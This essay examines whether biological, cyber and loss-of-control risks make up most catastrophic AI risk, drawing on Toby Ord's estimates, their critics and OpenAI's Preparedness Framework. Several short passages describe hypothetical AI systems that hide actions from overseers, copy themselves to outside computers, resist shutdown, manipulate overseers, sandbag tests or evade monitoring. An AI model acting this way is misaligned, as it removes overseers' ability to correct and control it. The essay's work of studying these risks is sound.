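# Whether biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks dominate catastrophic AI risk

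## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI systems will cause very large-scale harm or help people cause it. The harm might be thousands of deaths, a collapse of essential services or, in the most extreme scenarios, human extinction. Since late 2023, the companies that build the most capable systems have published policies for managing this risk, and legislators have begun to write rules about it. Much of this work concentrates on biological weapons (often together with chemical ones), cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems.

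People who defend a focus on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks hold that these three domains carry most of the catastrophic risk from AI, that safeguards built for them provide most of the benefit, and that all other hazards together add little. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued along similar lines about threats to humanity's survival in general. A government with a small budget for AI safety could use the claim about AI to decide roughly where to spend it, but if the claim is wrong, even excellent work in the three domains could leave much of the risk unreduced.

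### The three domains and who uses them

In the biological domain, the worry is that an AI model will supply expertise an attacker lacks. Someone with little laboratory training might use a model to plan how to produce a dangerous virus and to work out why an experiment failed, then release the virus and start a pandemic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, cites a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The report adds that some experts still expect equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures to stop most novices.

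A cyber catastrophe could begin with a model that finds flaws in widely used software and writes the code to exploit them. An attacker might then disable payment systems and power supplies at the same time, and set off a financial crash.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop, and it can happen without an attacker. In one imagined case, a system hides its actions from its overseers, copies itself onto outside computers and keeps pursuing its goal after its developers try to shut it down. Experts disagree about this risk more than about most questions in the field. According to Bengio and colleagues, some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others doubt that AI systems will ever have the necessary abilities, or expect people to catch the problem first through monitoring.

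Companies and lawmakers group biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks together. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed the safety frameworks of its members, which then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The Forum reported an emerging consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework covered at least two of them.

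This agreement is looser than it may sound. A framework that covers "at least two" of the three risks may omit the third. The Forum's headings are also broader than the plain names suggest, since the weapons heading includes nuclear material and the autonomy heading includes AI systems that improve themselves faster than governments can respond. The list is also recent. An earlier *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, written after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, named only the weapons and cyber domains and said that companies had not yet reached broad consensus on others such as autonomy.

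The Frontier Model Forum considers a framework most useful for a risk where the model adds danger beyond what existing tools already allow, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible pathway to it, and it could happen suddenly or be impossible to undo. OpenAI and Meta set out similar criteria in their own frameworks. A large hazard can fail to meet these criteria, for instance because it builds slowly and people could in principle reverse it along the way. The Forum's list of domains is therefore good evidence about which risks suit this kind of policy, but weaker evidence about where most of the harm lies, because the members did not set out to measure that.

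California's legislature used the same grouping in Senate Bill 53, a law on large AI developers finalized in September 2025. The law's opening findings, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk.

Other experts cut the field differently. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories with eight entries:

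| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

The three domains are three of these eight entries. Bengio and colleagues do not weigh the entries against one another, and they warn that a risk's inclusion does not make it likely or severe, so the count does not show that the three domains make up three-eighths of the risk. They also narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left out subjects they had covered a year earlier, such as bias and privacy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses four different headings (misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, and social cognition and structure),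 none of which matches one of the three domains. The number of risks on a list depends a good deal on what its makers include and how they group it.

### Three statements in one

The claim bundles together three statements, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others:

- The three domains hold most of the expected harm.
- Targeted safeguards remove most of that harm.
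- The long tail adds up to little.

A targeted safeguard is a measure against one named risk, such as a filter that blocks help with pathogens. The long tail is the set of all hazards outside the three domains, including those nobody has foreseen.

Safeguards might achieve little in the three domains even if those domains account for nine-tenths of the expected harm. A company can filter its own service, but anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and Bengio and colleagues note that users can strip the safeguards from such models. Conversely, safeguards might work very well in the three domains even if those domains account for only half the harm.

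The claim that the three domains account for most of the risk is separate from the claim that the long tail contains little. If the domains account for 95% of ten million expected deaths, the tail still accounts for 500,000. Whether that is "little" depends on the comparison, which could be with the whole risk, the cost of reducing the tail risk, or the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

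### Expected harm and the concentration share

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If hazard number *i* has probability *p*ᵢ over some stated period and would do harm of size *s*ᵢ, its expected harm is *p*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ, and the total for all hazards is the sum:

*H* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + …

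A 10% chance of an event that kills 10,000 people comes to 1,000 expected deaths. A 1% chance of an event that kills a million people comes to 10,000, so the less likely event accounts for ten times as many expected deaths.

The concentration share is the fraction of total expected catastrophic harm that comes from the three domains:

concentration share = expected harm from the three domains ÷ expected harm from all hazards

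The three domains "dominate" catastrophic risk if this fraction is high, but the threshold is a matter of choice. Anything above a half would count as "most", though justifying a policy that ignored everything else would require a much larger fraction.

Severity is hard to compare because harms are measured in different units. Deaths and dollars cannot be added without an exchange rate between them, and a loss of human autonomy is even harder to measure in either unit. Anyone who counts only deaths has already assumed that harm to the labour market contributes almost nothing.

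The same hazard can also cause very different amounts of harm. Most cyberattacks are a nuisance, a few cost billions, and one might conceivably do far worse. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up much of the total. This is different from the "long tail", which here means the hazards outside the three domains, whatever their size. If harms are heavy-tailed, the concentration share depends largely on rare extreme outcomes, some of which may fall outside the three domains.

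### Where the bar sits

"Catastrophic" means harm above some threshold, and the thresholds in use differ widely. Senate Bill 53, in AGORA's copy, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The UK's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, sets it at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. The Forum's own threshold is severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. People who study existential risk set the threshold at extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

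Moving the bar can change the answer. The probabilities below are invented, purely to show how.

| Hazard | Chance of an event with more than 50 deaths | Chance of an event with more than a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 3% | 1% |
| Cyberattacks | 20% | 0.05% |
| Loss of control | 2% | 1% |
| Everything else | 25% | 0.2% |
| Three domains as part of the sum | 50% | 91% |

With the low bar, half of the summed probability lies outside the three domains, much of it perhaps in ordinary failures of unreliable software. With the high bar, almost all lies inside them. But a higher bar does not always increase the three domains' share. If "everything else" also included a 3% chance of a war that kills more than a million people, the figure in the right-hand column would fall from 91% to 39%.

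A threshold can also exclude hazards for reasons other than size. California's definition applies only to a single incident, so harm that accumulates in small amounts over years never qualifies, however large the total. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This wording places nearly all catastrophic risk in the three domains by definition. That may be sensible in a law that has to give companies definite duties, but it isn't evidence that the three domains dominate the risk in practice.

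### Hazards that overlap

Adding up hazards works only if each harm is counted once, but real hazards overlap. Bengio and colleagues say that their own categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. In their account of loss of control, an AI system that resists shutdown might use hacking skills to hold off the people trying to regain control, and might manipulate its overseers to avoid notice. The same catastrophe could then be classified as a cyberattack, manipulation, or loss of control.

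For two events A and B, the chance that at least one of them happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the chance of a cyber catastrophe is 2%, the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe is 3%, and the chance of a catastrophe that is both is 1%, then the chance of either kind is 4%. Adding the first two figures gives 5% because it counts the overlap twice.

Overlap among the three domains inflates their total. Overlap between a domain and the long tail creates a different problem, because analysts must decide where to count the shared risk. For example, a total of 10 points of risk might include seven from the three domains alone, one from the tail alone, and two from routes that involve both, such as a war in which one side releases a biological weapon. Two analysts could agree on all of these facts, yet one would report a concentration share of 90% by counting the two shared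 points under "biological", and the other would report 70% by counting them under "war".

Some conditions raise risk without being hazards themselves. Bengio and colleagues call a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe a "risk factor", and give poor cybersecurity as an example, since it could let malicious actors obtain an AI system and misuse it. A risk factor raises several terms in the sum at once but is not a term itself, so it can easily be missed in a list of separate hazards.

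### Before and after safeguards

A simplified example treats all harms as equally severe and assumes that no two hazards overlap, so their probabilities can be added. Three large hazards have probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%, for a total of 10 percentage points. Twenty small hazards have a probability of 0.2% each. Each small hazard looks negligible, at a tenth of the probability of the least likely large hazard, but together they contribute 4 of the 14 percentage points, or 29%.

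If each small hazard were ten times less likely, at 0.02%, the tail would shrink to 0.4 points out of 10.4, or 4%. A forecaster would struggle to tell 0.02% from 0.2% for any single hazard, yet at 0.2% the tail makes up more than a quarter of the total.

(The Frontier Model Forum describes similar arithmetic among AI models. Each new model may add only a small amount of risk, too little to cross a company's threshold, while the increases from many models compound. The Forum's name for this is "risk creep".)

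Next, introduce safeguards that remove 80% of the large hazards and do nothing about the small ones. The 10 points become 2.

| Each small hazard | Total before | Tail's share before | Total after | Tail's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 14 points | 29% | 6 points | 67% |
| 0.02% | 10.4 points | 4% | 2.4 points | 17% |

In the top row, the safeguards cut the total by more than half, but 4 of the remaining 6 points are tail. The tail's share is therefore 29% before safeguards and 67% after, and which figure is relevant depends on whether the safeguards are working yet. If they are not yet in place, the relevant figure is 29%, which is a reason to start with the large hazards. Once they work, it is 67%. The tail's share keeps rising as the safeguards improve. At 95% effectiveness, the large hazards fall to half a point and the tail makes up 89% of what is left.

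Companies already draw this distinction within a single domain. In the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed, one threshold is the point at which a model's abilities could enable extreme harm if the company released it without further safeguards. Another concerns residual risk, the danger that remains after the company adds safeguards.

Even if the tail of small hazards holds two-thirds of the remaining risk, it may not be the best place for the next unit of effort. Eliminating one small hazard removes 0.2 points of risk. Cutting what remains of the large hazards by a tenth removes the same amount and may well be easier. The small hazards become a better target if a single measure can reduce many of them together. Bengio and colleagues list several measures that apply across risks, including outside audits, incident response plans, and designs that keep a human in charge of critical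 functions. They found little concrete evidence so far on how well such measures work for AI.

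## Toby Ord's risk table and the argument for concentrating on a few risks

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance that each major threat Ord could identify will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years, and gives a separate estimate for threats nobody has identified yet. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. Most rows in the book's table of estimates have little to do with AI.

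| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 52.7% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 17.6% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 17.6% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 10.5% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
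| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | under 0.001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | under 0.001% |

The eleven estimates add up to about 19%. Ord gives the total as 1 in 6, or roughly 17%. Part of the gap comes from overlap between the risks. If they were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 18%, which rounds to 1 in 6.

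### How Ord arrived at the numbers

Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#72*; Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that the table's figures are subjective estimates meant to show the right order of magnitude. He did not expect the chapters on each risk to compel readers to arrive at the same figures.

The evidence behind the rows varies widely. Natural risks have a track record, since *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. So the natural risk must be much lower than 1% per century, even counting hazards nobody has discovered, as long as the risk hasn't been rising.

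No such record exists for engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Ord got the 10% for AI in the top row by multiplying two judgements, a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Someone who put the second figure at 2% would get 1%, and it's hard to see what observation available in 2020 could have shown which estimate was right.

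### The inference on page 168

Ord concludes that because the risks differ so much in size, it is extremely important to work on the right ones. A few large risks also make up most of the total, so the total is very sensitive to the estimates for those few, and they are among the least well understood risks. Ord therefore considers a better understanding of the top risks a priority in itself.

Tripling Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war would raise the sum of his estimates by 0.2 percentage points. Tripling all seven of the smallest risks would add only 0.6 points, while tripling the AI estimate would add 20 points and roughly double the sum. Ord warns in the table's caption that each estimate could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even that margin surprisingly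 narrow for such a subject.

This is a good argument for concentrating effort, but the rows that make the table so concentrated also have the least evidence behind them.

Ord does not conclude that the largest risk should get all the money, either. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a writing challenge, quotes his "Principle of Proportionality" from page 182. Under this principle, the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its share of the total when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which are more tractable. Applied to his table, the principle would put about $53 million of a $100 million budget into AI, $18 million into engineered pandemics, $28 million into the unforeseen and "other" human-made risks, and less than $2 million into everything else.

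The critics object that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability, meaning how much a given effort would reduce each risk, and that the principle rests on a conjecture without a published proof. They think tractability probably differs between risks, because scientists understand biological risk fairly well and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas nobody has a precise account of how unaligned AI would cause a catastrophe.

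Elga et al. (2025) compared how people divide a budget among disasters with the best possible division. In their formula, *s*ᵢ is the chance of surviving risk *i* with no spending, *a*ᵢ is the improvement from spending the whole budget on it, and *v*ᵢ is the fraction of the budget actually spent on it. The goal is to maximise the product of (*s*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ) over all the risks. Suppose the whole budget could cut one risk from 10% to 9%, or another from 3% to 1%. Spending everything on the larger risk gives an 88.3% chance of surviving both, while spending everything on the smaller one gives 89.1%. The size of a risk limits how much anyone can gain by working on it but doesn't determine the gain from the next dollar.

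### The 28% in the catch-all rows

AI and engineered pandemics, the rows closest to loss of control and biological weapons, make up 70% of the sum. Cyberattacks have no row of their own. Two catch-all rows account for 5.3 percentage points, or 28% of the sum. Ord puts "unforeseen" human-made risks at 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. According to Aird, the "other" row, at 1 in 50, covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, contamination by microbes from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments.

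Ord's table supports concentrating on a few risks, but a large share of the risk in it comes from elsewhere. Someone choosing a single risk to study would still choose AI. Eliminating the risks from both AI and engineered pandemics would remove 70% of the sum of the table's estimates, but would still leave a risk of more than 5% this century.

The 28% is uncertain. If AI and engineered pandemics were each three times less likely than Ord thought, and the risks in the two catch-all rows three times more likely, those two rows would make up 77% of the sum. If all four errors were in the opposite direction, the two rows would make up 4%. Both cases are within the margin of error that Ord describes.

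Ord's estimates assume that people will respond to these dangers as they grow. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the total would be about 1 in 3, instead of 1 in 6, under "business as usual". Asked what efforts would make the difference, Ord talked about AI and engineered pandemics, where near misses would probably alert people to the danger. If all of the extra risk belonged to those two, the catch-all rows would make up only about 16% of the total without that response, compared with 28% with it.

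The top row may also cover more than loss of control. Aird could not tell from the book which kinds of AI catastrophe the 1 in 10 includes. A system that pursues its own goals against its operators clearly belongs there. Aird also considers systems that make a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, faithfully serve a malicious operator, pursue what people believe they value instead of what they really value, or destabilise nuclear strategy as a by-product. If Ord meant to include all of these, loss of control accounts for less than 53% of the sum. If he left some out, they belong elsewhere in the table, and the total may be too low.

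Aird was surprised at how high the catch-all rows were, and concluded that if Ord's figures are about right, they strengthen the case for broad measures such as research into which problems matter most and better decision-making in institutions, because nobody can build a safeguard against an unforeseen risk. *A critique of The Precipice* goes further and recommends raising humanity's general resilience to an acceptable level before turning to particular risks. That would mean protecting supplies of food, water, medicine and energy, and preserving the knowledge survivors would need to rebuild. These measures could help after many disasters, but they would do little against an AI system that kept people from recovering.

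### How concentration depends on the shape of the ranking

Risk falls steeply at the top of Ord's table, but it need not do so in every ranked list of hazards. Suppose there are 24 hazards, and the expected harm of the hazard ranked *k* is proportional to 1/*k*ˢ, where a larger *s* means a steeper decline. At *s* = 0, all the hazards have the same expected harm. At *s* = 1, the tenth hazard has a tenth of the expected harm of the first, and at *s* = 2 it has a hundredth.

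The share of the top three is (1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ) divided by the sum of all 24 terms. At *s* = 1, that is 1.83 divided by 3.78, or 49%.

| Exponent *s* | Share of the top hazard | Share of the top three | Hazards needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 12.5% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27% | 17 |
| 1 | 26% | 49% | 12 |
| 2 | 62% | 85% | 3 |

Whether three domains dominate therefore depends on how steeply expected harm falls from one hazard to the next. At *s* = 2, a policy that covers the top three leaves 15% of the expected harm unaddressed. At *s* = 1, it leaves half, even though the first hazard is still 24 times as bad as the last.

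The estimates in Ord's eleven rows fall off about as steeply as the formula with *s* = 2. The top three hold 88% of the sum, compared with 87% for eleven hazards that follow the formula exactly. But one of those three is "unforeseen human-made risks", which isn't a domain anybody can target, so a large part of the total isn't tied to a specific risk even though the list is very concentrated.

How an analyst groups risks into rows also affects how important each one looks. If the five items under "other human-made risks" had equal shares, each would be 0.4%. Listed separately, they would look minor next to AI, though each would still be four times the risk from nuclear war.

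Analysts also have to rank risks by estimates, and errors in estimates tend to make the differences between risks look larger than they are. Suppose 24 hazards are equally dangerous, and a forecaster overestimates three of them tenfold, underestimates another three tenfold and gets the other 18 right. The top three would then account for 62% of the estimated total risk, when their true share is 12.5%.

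Statisticians call the tendency to overestimate the top-ranked option the optimizer's curse. The blogger titotal (2026) simulated it for existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high*. Each run drew true probabilities for 100 threats from a power law, under which large risks are much rarer than small ones. It then multiplied each probability by a random error to produce an estimate, which fell within a factor of 100 of the truth about 68% of the time, and selected the threat with the highest estimate. Over thousands of runs, the highest estimate was too high by a median factor of about 60,000.

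That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. With ten threats instead of 100 it falls to about 1,000, and it changes roughly a hundredfold for each order of magnitude in the typical error. The choice of a power law is the most doubtful part, as titotal acknowledges, because nobody can observe the true probabilities. The simulation also ignores correlations between threats. For these reasons, dividing Ord's 1 in 10 by 60,000 would be a mistake.

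In the same model, when half the threats ("grounded") had errors of one order of magnitude and half ("speculative") had errors of two, the most dangerous-looking speculative threat appeared 175 times worse than the most dangerous-looking grounded one but was actually four times less dangerous. Ord's table puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. That gap could be real, but an analyst with much noisier information about AI than about nuclear war could produce one as large by accident. The same doubt applies to the catch-all rows, which are as speculative as anything else in the table.

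### What the single big jump does and doesn't show

Another argument for concentration comes from the mathematics of heavy-tailed losses. Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary, in *The principle of a single big jump*, describe as a "folklore fact" the idea that when a sum of heavy-tailed quantities gets very large, one enormous term is essentially responsible. For independent losses with the same suitably heavy-tailed distribution,

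P(sum > *x*) ≈ P(largest > *x*) for large *x*,

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *x* grows.

*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) explains that light-tailed quantities behave differently. When the sum of two such quantities is large, both tend to contribute equally. For example, two adults with a combined height of 4.2 metres are probably both very tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two adults have $20 billion between them, one most likely has nearly all of it.

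A small example shows how quickly the effect grows. Suppose two independent hazards each have a 1/*x* chance of causing a loss greater than *x*, for any *x* of at least 1. The two losses together have a 24.4% chance of exceeding 10, and there is a 19% chance that at least one of them exceeds 10 on its own. So in 78% of the cases where the total exceeds 10, a single loss would have been enough. That share rises to 95% for totals above 100 and 99% for totals above 1,000.

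If AI harms are heavy-tailed in this way, one event will probably account for most of an extreme loss. This doesn't imply that a few domains account for most of the risk, or that anyone could predict which domain the event will come from. The two hazards in the example are identical, so either is equally likely to produce the big jump. With 24 identical hazards, the chance that the jump comes from any three picked in advance is 3 in 24, or 12.5%, the same as the top-three share in a completely flat ranking.

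When the hazards differ, the ones with the heaviest tails are more likely to produce the jump. Analysts could identify those hazards if they knew how heavy each tail was, but they don't have that information.

Catastrophes also fit the theorem's conditions imperfectly. *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (2021) analyzes a case in which the terms depend on one another, and the terms that follow the big jump also contribute to the total. A war that set off cyberattacks and then a famine would be a comparable sequence spanning several domains. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) points out that in real physical systems a finite speed limit cuts off the far tail. The size of the world's population similarly limits deaths, so the approximation may fail close to extinction, the region Ord's table covers.

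### Fodor's criticism and the replies

In a 2020 review of *The Precipice*, James Fodor criticized Ord's estimates for the two largest named risks. He objected, among other things, that Ord gives no derivation for the numbers, so nobody can check them. Fodor instead split each catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

For extinction through an engineered pandemic, Fodor required five things:

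- a pathogen capable of it can exist at all (1%);
- making it becomes feasible within the century (10%);
- someone produces and releases it (20%);
- public health measures fail in all major nations (10%);
- medicine fails to produce a remedy in time (10%).

The product is 2 in a million, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. The first figure is low because it is hard to kill everyone. If about 7,000 survivors could keep the species going, a pandemic would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of people to end it.

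Fodor gave a 50% chance that AI systems able to outperform humans at essentially everything will arrive within the century. Fodor then gave a 10% chance to each of three further steps, which were that such a system can take power, that it has a reason to, and that it causes extinction or keeps control permanently. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000, compared with Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. Fodor argued that power depends on cooperation and loyalty as well as intelligence, that an AI system need not single-mindedly maximise anything, and that its goals could change after it took over.

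Fodor asked readers not to take the specific numbers very seriously. But if Fodor's two figures replace Ord's and everything else stays the same, the sum drops from 19% to 5.7%, AI falls below nuclear war, and the catch-all rows make up 94% of the total. A sceptic who cut the top two rows that sharply would presumably cut the catch-all rows too, so the 94% doesn't reflect anyone's actual view. Still, criticism of the largest estimates doesn't show that the remaining risk is small.

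Replies to the review contested both chains. A commenter with a background in biosecurity agreed that causing extinction with a pandemic would be extremely hard at present, but thought 1% was too low a probability that such a pathogen is possible. Evolution does not select for pathogens that wipe out their hosts, so natural diseases reveal little about what deliberate design could achieve. The same commenter pointed out that states, above all the Soviet Union, did build biological weapons meant to spread widely and kill civilians, which undercuts the argument that nobody would want them. Fodor's pandemic estimate also covers only extinction, while Ord's includes a collapse that humanity survives but never recovers from.

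For AI, one researcher put different probabilities on Fodor's four steps (80%, 5%, 30% and 99%) and got about 1%. The researcher then objected that the steps assume a single system seizes power, when many systems might want power and get it by coordinating. Merging the two middle steps to allow for this, with a combined probability of 10%, gave 8%. The estimate came close to Ord's figure only because the researcher changed the steps. An estimate broken into steps is easier to check than a bare number, but it includes only the routes to catastrophe that its maker thought of, and each omitted route lowers the result.

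Part of Fodor's case has aged badly. Fodor expected advanced AI to need substantially new ideas because of the limits of deep learning in 2020, including its need for a clear measure of success. In 2023 the researcher who had redrawn Fodor's chain added a note saying that the point about measures of success no longer held, given systems such as ChatGPT. Fodor's complaint about missing derivations has held up better. David Thorstad later argued in *Exaggerating the risks* that Ord gives too little support for the book's figures for both natural and engineered pandemics. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay addressed to policymakers, makes a similar complaint about all forecasts of extinction from AI.

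### What Ord changed in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, four years after the book, Ord reviewed how the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI had changed. He judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because the world was no longer on the worst emissions path and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He judged that the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was two years from expiring, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk had withdrawn.

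Ord called the picture mixed for pandemics and AI. Covid exposed weak institutions, but it also showed that several vaccines could be ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Language models might help more people learn to engineer pathogens. In AI, the leading systems had changed from game-playing agents, which had no information about human values, to language models trained on a vast amount of human writing. Ord considered this change very important because language models are not inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in the book did not directly apply to them. But Ord also expected people to build powerful agents out of them, and developers have since done so, which makes the change less reassuring. Ord thought governance had improved, but saw a new race among the largest technology companies as counting against that improvement.

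None of this led Ord to change his estimates. These were round figures, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and he judged that none of the four risks had changed by that much. He did not review the unforeseen and "other" human-made risks, though in his 2020 table they carry about 27 times as much risk as nuclear war and climate change combined.

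## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide which risks to track

Ord gives a probability for every row of the table in *The Precipice*, so readers can add up the probabilities and dispute them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a probability for each risk when explaining which ones it tracks. OpenAI publishes criteria that a risk must meet before the company will track it closely, while Anthropic describes how it weighs likelihood, damage and other factors. The two companies end up with different lists.

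### OpenAI's criteria

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is based on the company's belief that a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The economic threshold is at least a hundred times California's threshold of $1 billion. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

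Three capabilities qualify as "Tracked Categories", the ones OpenAI tests for most closely. Each has two thresholds.

| Tracked category | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention |
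| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

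A model that reaches "High" in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

To become a tracked category, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
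- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model in the area reaches the severe-harm bar. (A threat model is a described route from an AI capability to a specific harm.)
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
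- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

"Severe" is the only criterion that concerns the size of the harm, and it sets only a minimum, so a route to 5,000 deaths and a route to five billion both qualify. "Plausible" requires that a pathway to the harm exists, but not that the harm is likely. "Net new" helps to separate the harm AI adds from harm that would happen anyway, a distinction that any estimate of AI risk also needs. "Measurable" depends on the state of testing, and "instantaneous or irremediable" on how the harm unfolds.

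So the criteria don't include probability times severity, which determines the concentration share. For example, one hypothetical hazard might have a 1% chance of suddenly killing 10,000 people, while another has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people over a decade, during which governments could step in at any time. The expected deaths are 100 for the first and 5,000 for the second, but only the first can qualify.

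A company could still have good reason to prioritize sudden harms over slow ones. OpenAI runs most of these tests before it releases a model, and a sudden or irreversible harm leaves little chance to fix anything afterwards. Regulators, researchers and the company may have years to notice a slow harm and respond, though they may not do so.

The "measurable" criterion is harder to defend as a guide to where risk lies, because the lack of a good test for a danger doesn't make the danger smaller. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it keeps a second list for dangers that don't yet meet its criteria.

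### What OpenAI took off its tracked list

OpenAI published the first version of the framework, a beta, in December 2023. It tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological threats to the second list, and split autonomy into parts.

OpenAI calls the second list "Research Categories". It has five entries: nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, and undermining safeguards. These either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks.

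OpenAI gave two kinds of reason for moving nuclear threats. The first concerns likelihood, since building a bomb requires fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of expertise. The second is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the problem outside a classified setting. OpenAI did not argue that a nuclear catastrophe would be small, and said it would put nuclear research first because it judged nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones.

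OpenAI's split of autonomy risks into tracked and research categories matters more for the three-domain claim. Long-range autonomy, replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards are close to what most people mean by loss of control, and all four are research categories. OpenAI said the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication weren't mature enough for tracking. It does track self-improvement, which is less directly connected to loss of control. The worry is that AI research could speed up until people can't keep up with overseeing it or controlling the AI system that does it.

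OpenAI's research list has practical consequences. If a model reaches "High" in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model acting harmfully. It also warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy could get around the company's monitoring. But OpenAI treats loss of control mostly as something that makes other risks worse.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework altogether. It argued that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions and that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria, but didn't specify which criteria they fail. A propaganda campaign that erodes trust over several years would presumably be too slow to qualify, and it would be difficult to trace thousands of deaths to it. In its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through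 its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI had set stricter conditions for tracking a risk, which persuasion didn't meet, but it cited no evidence that the risk had shrunk since 2023.

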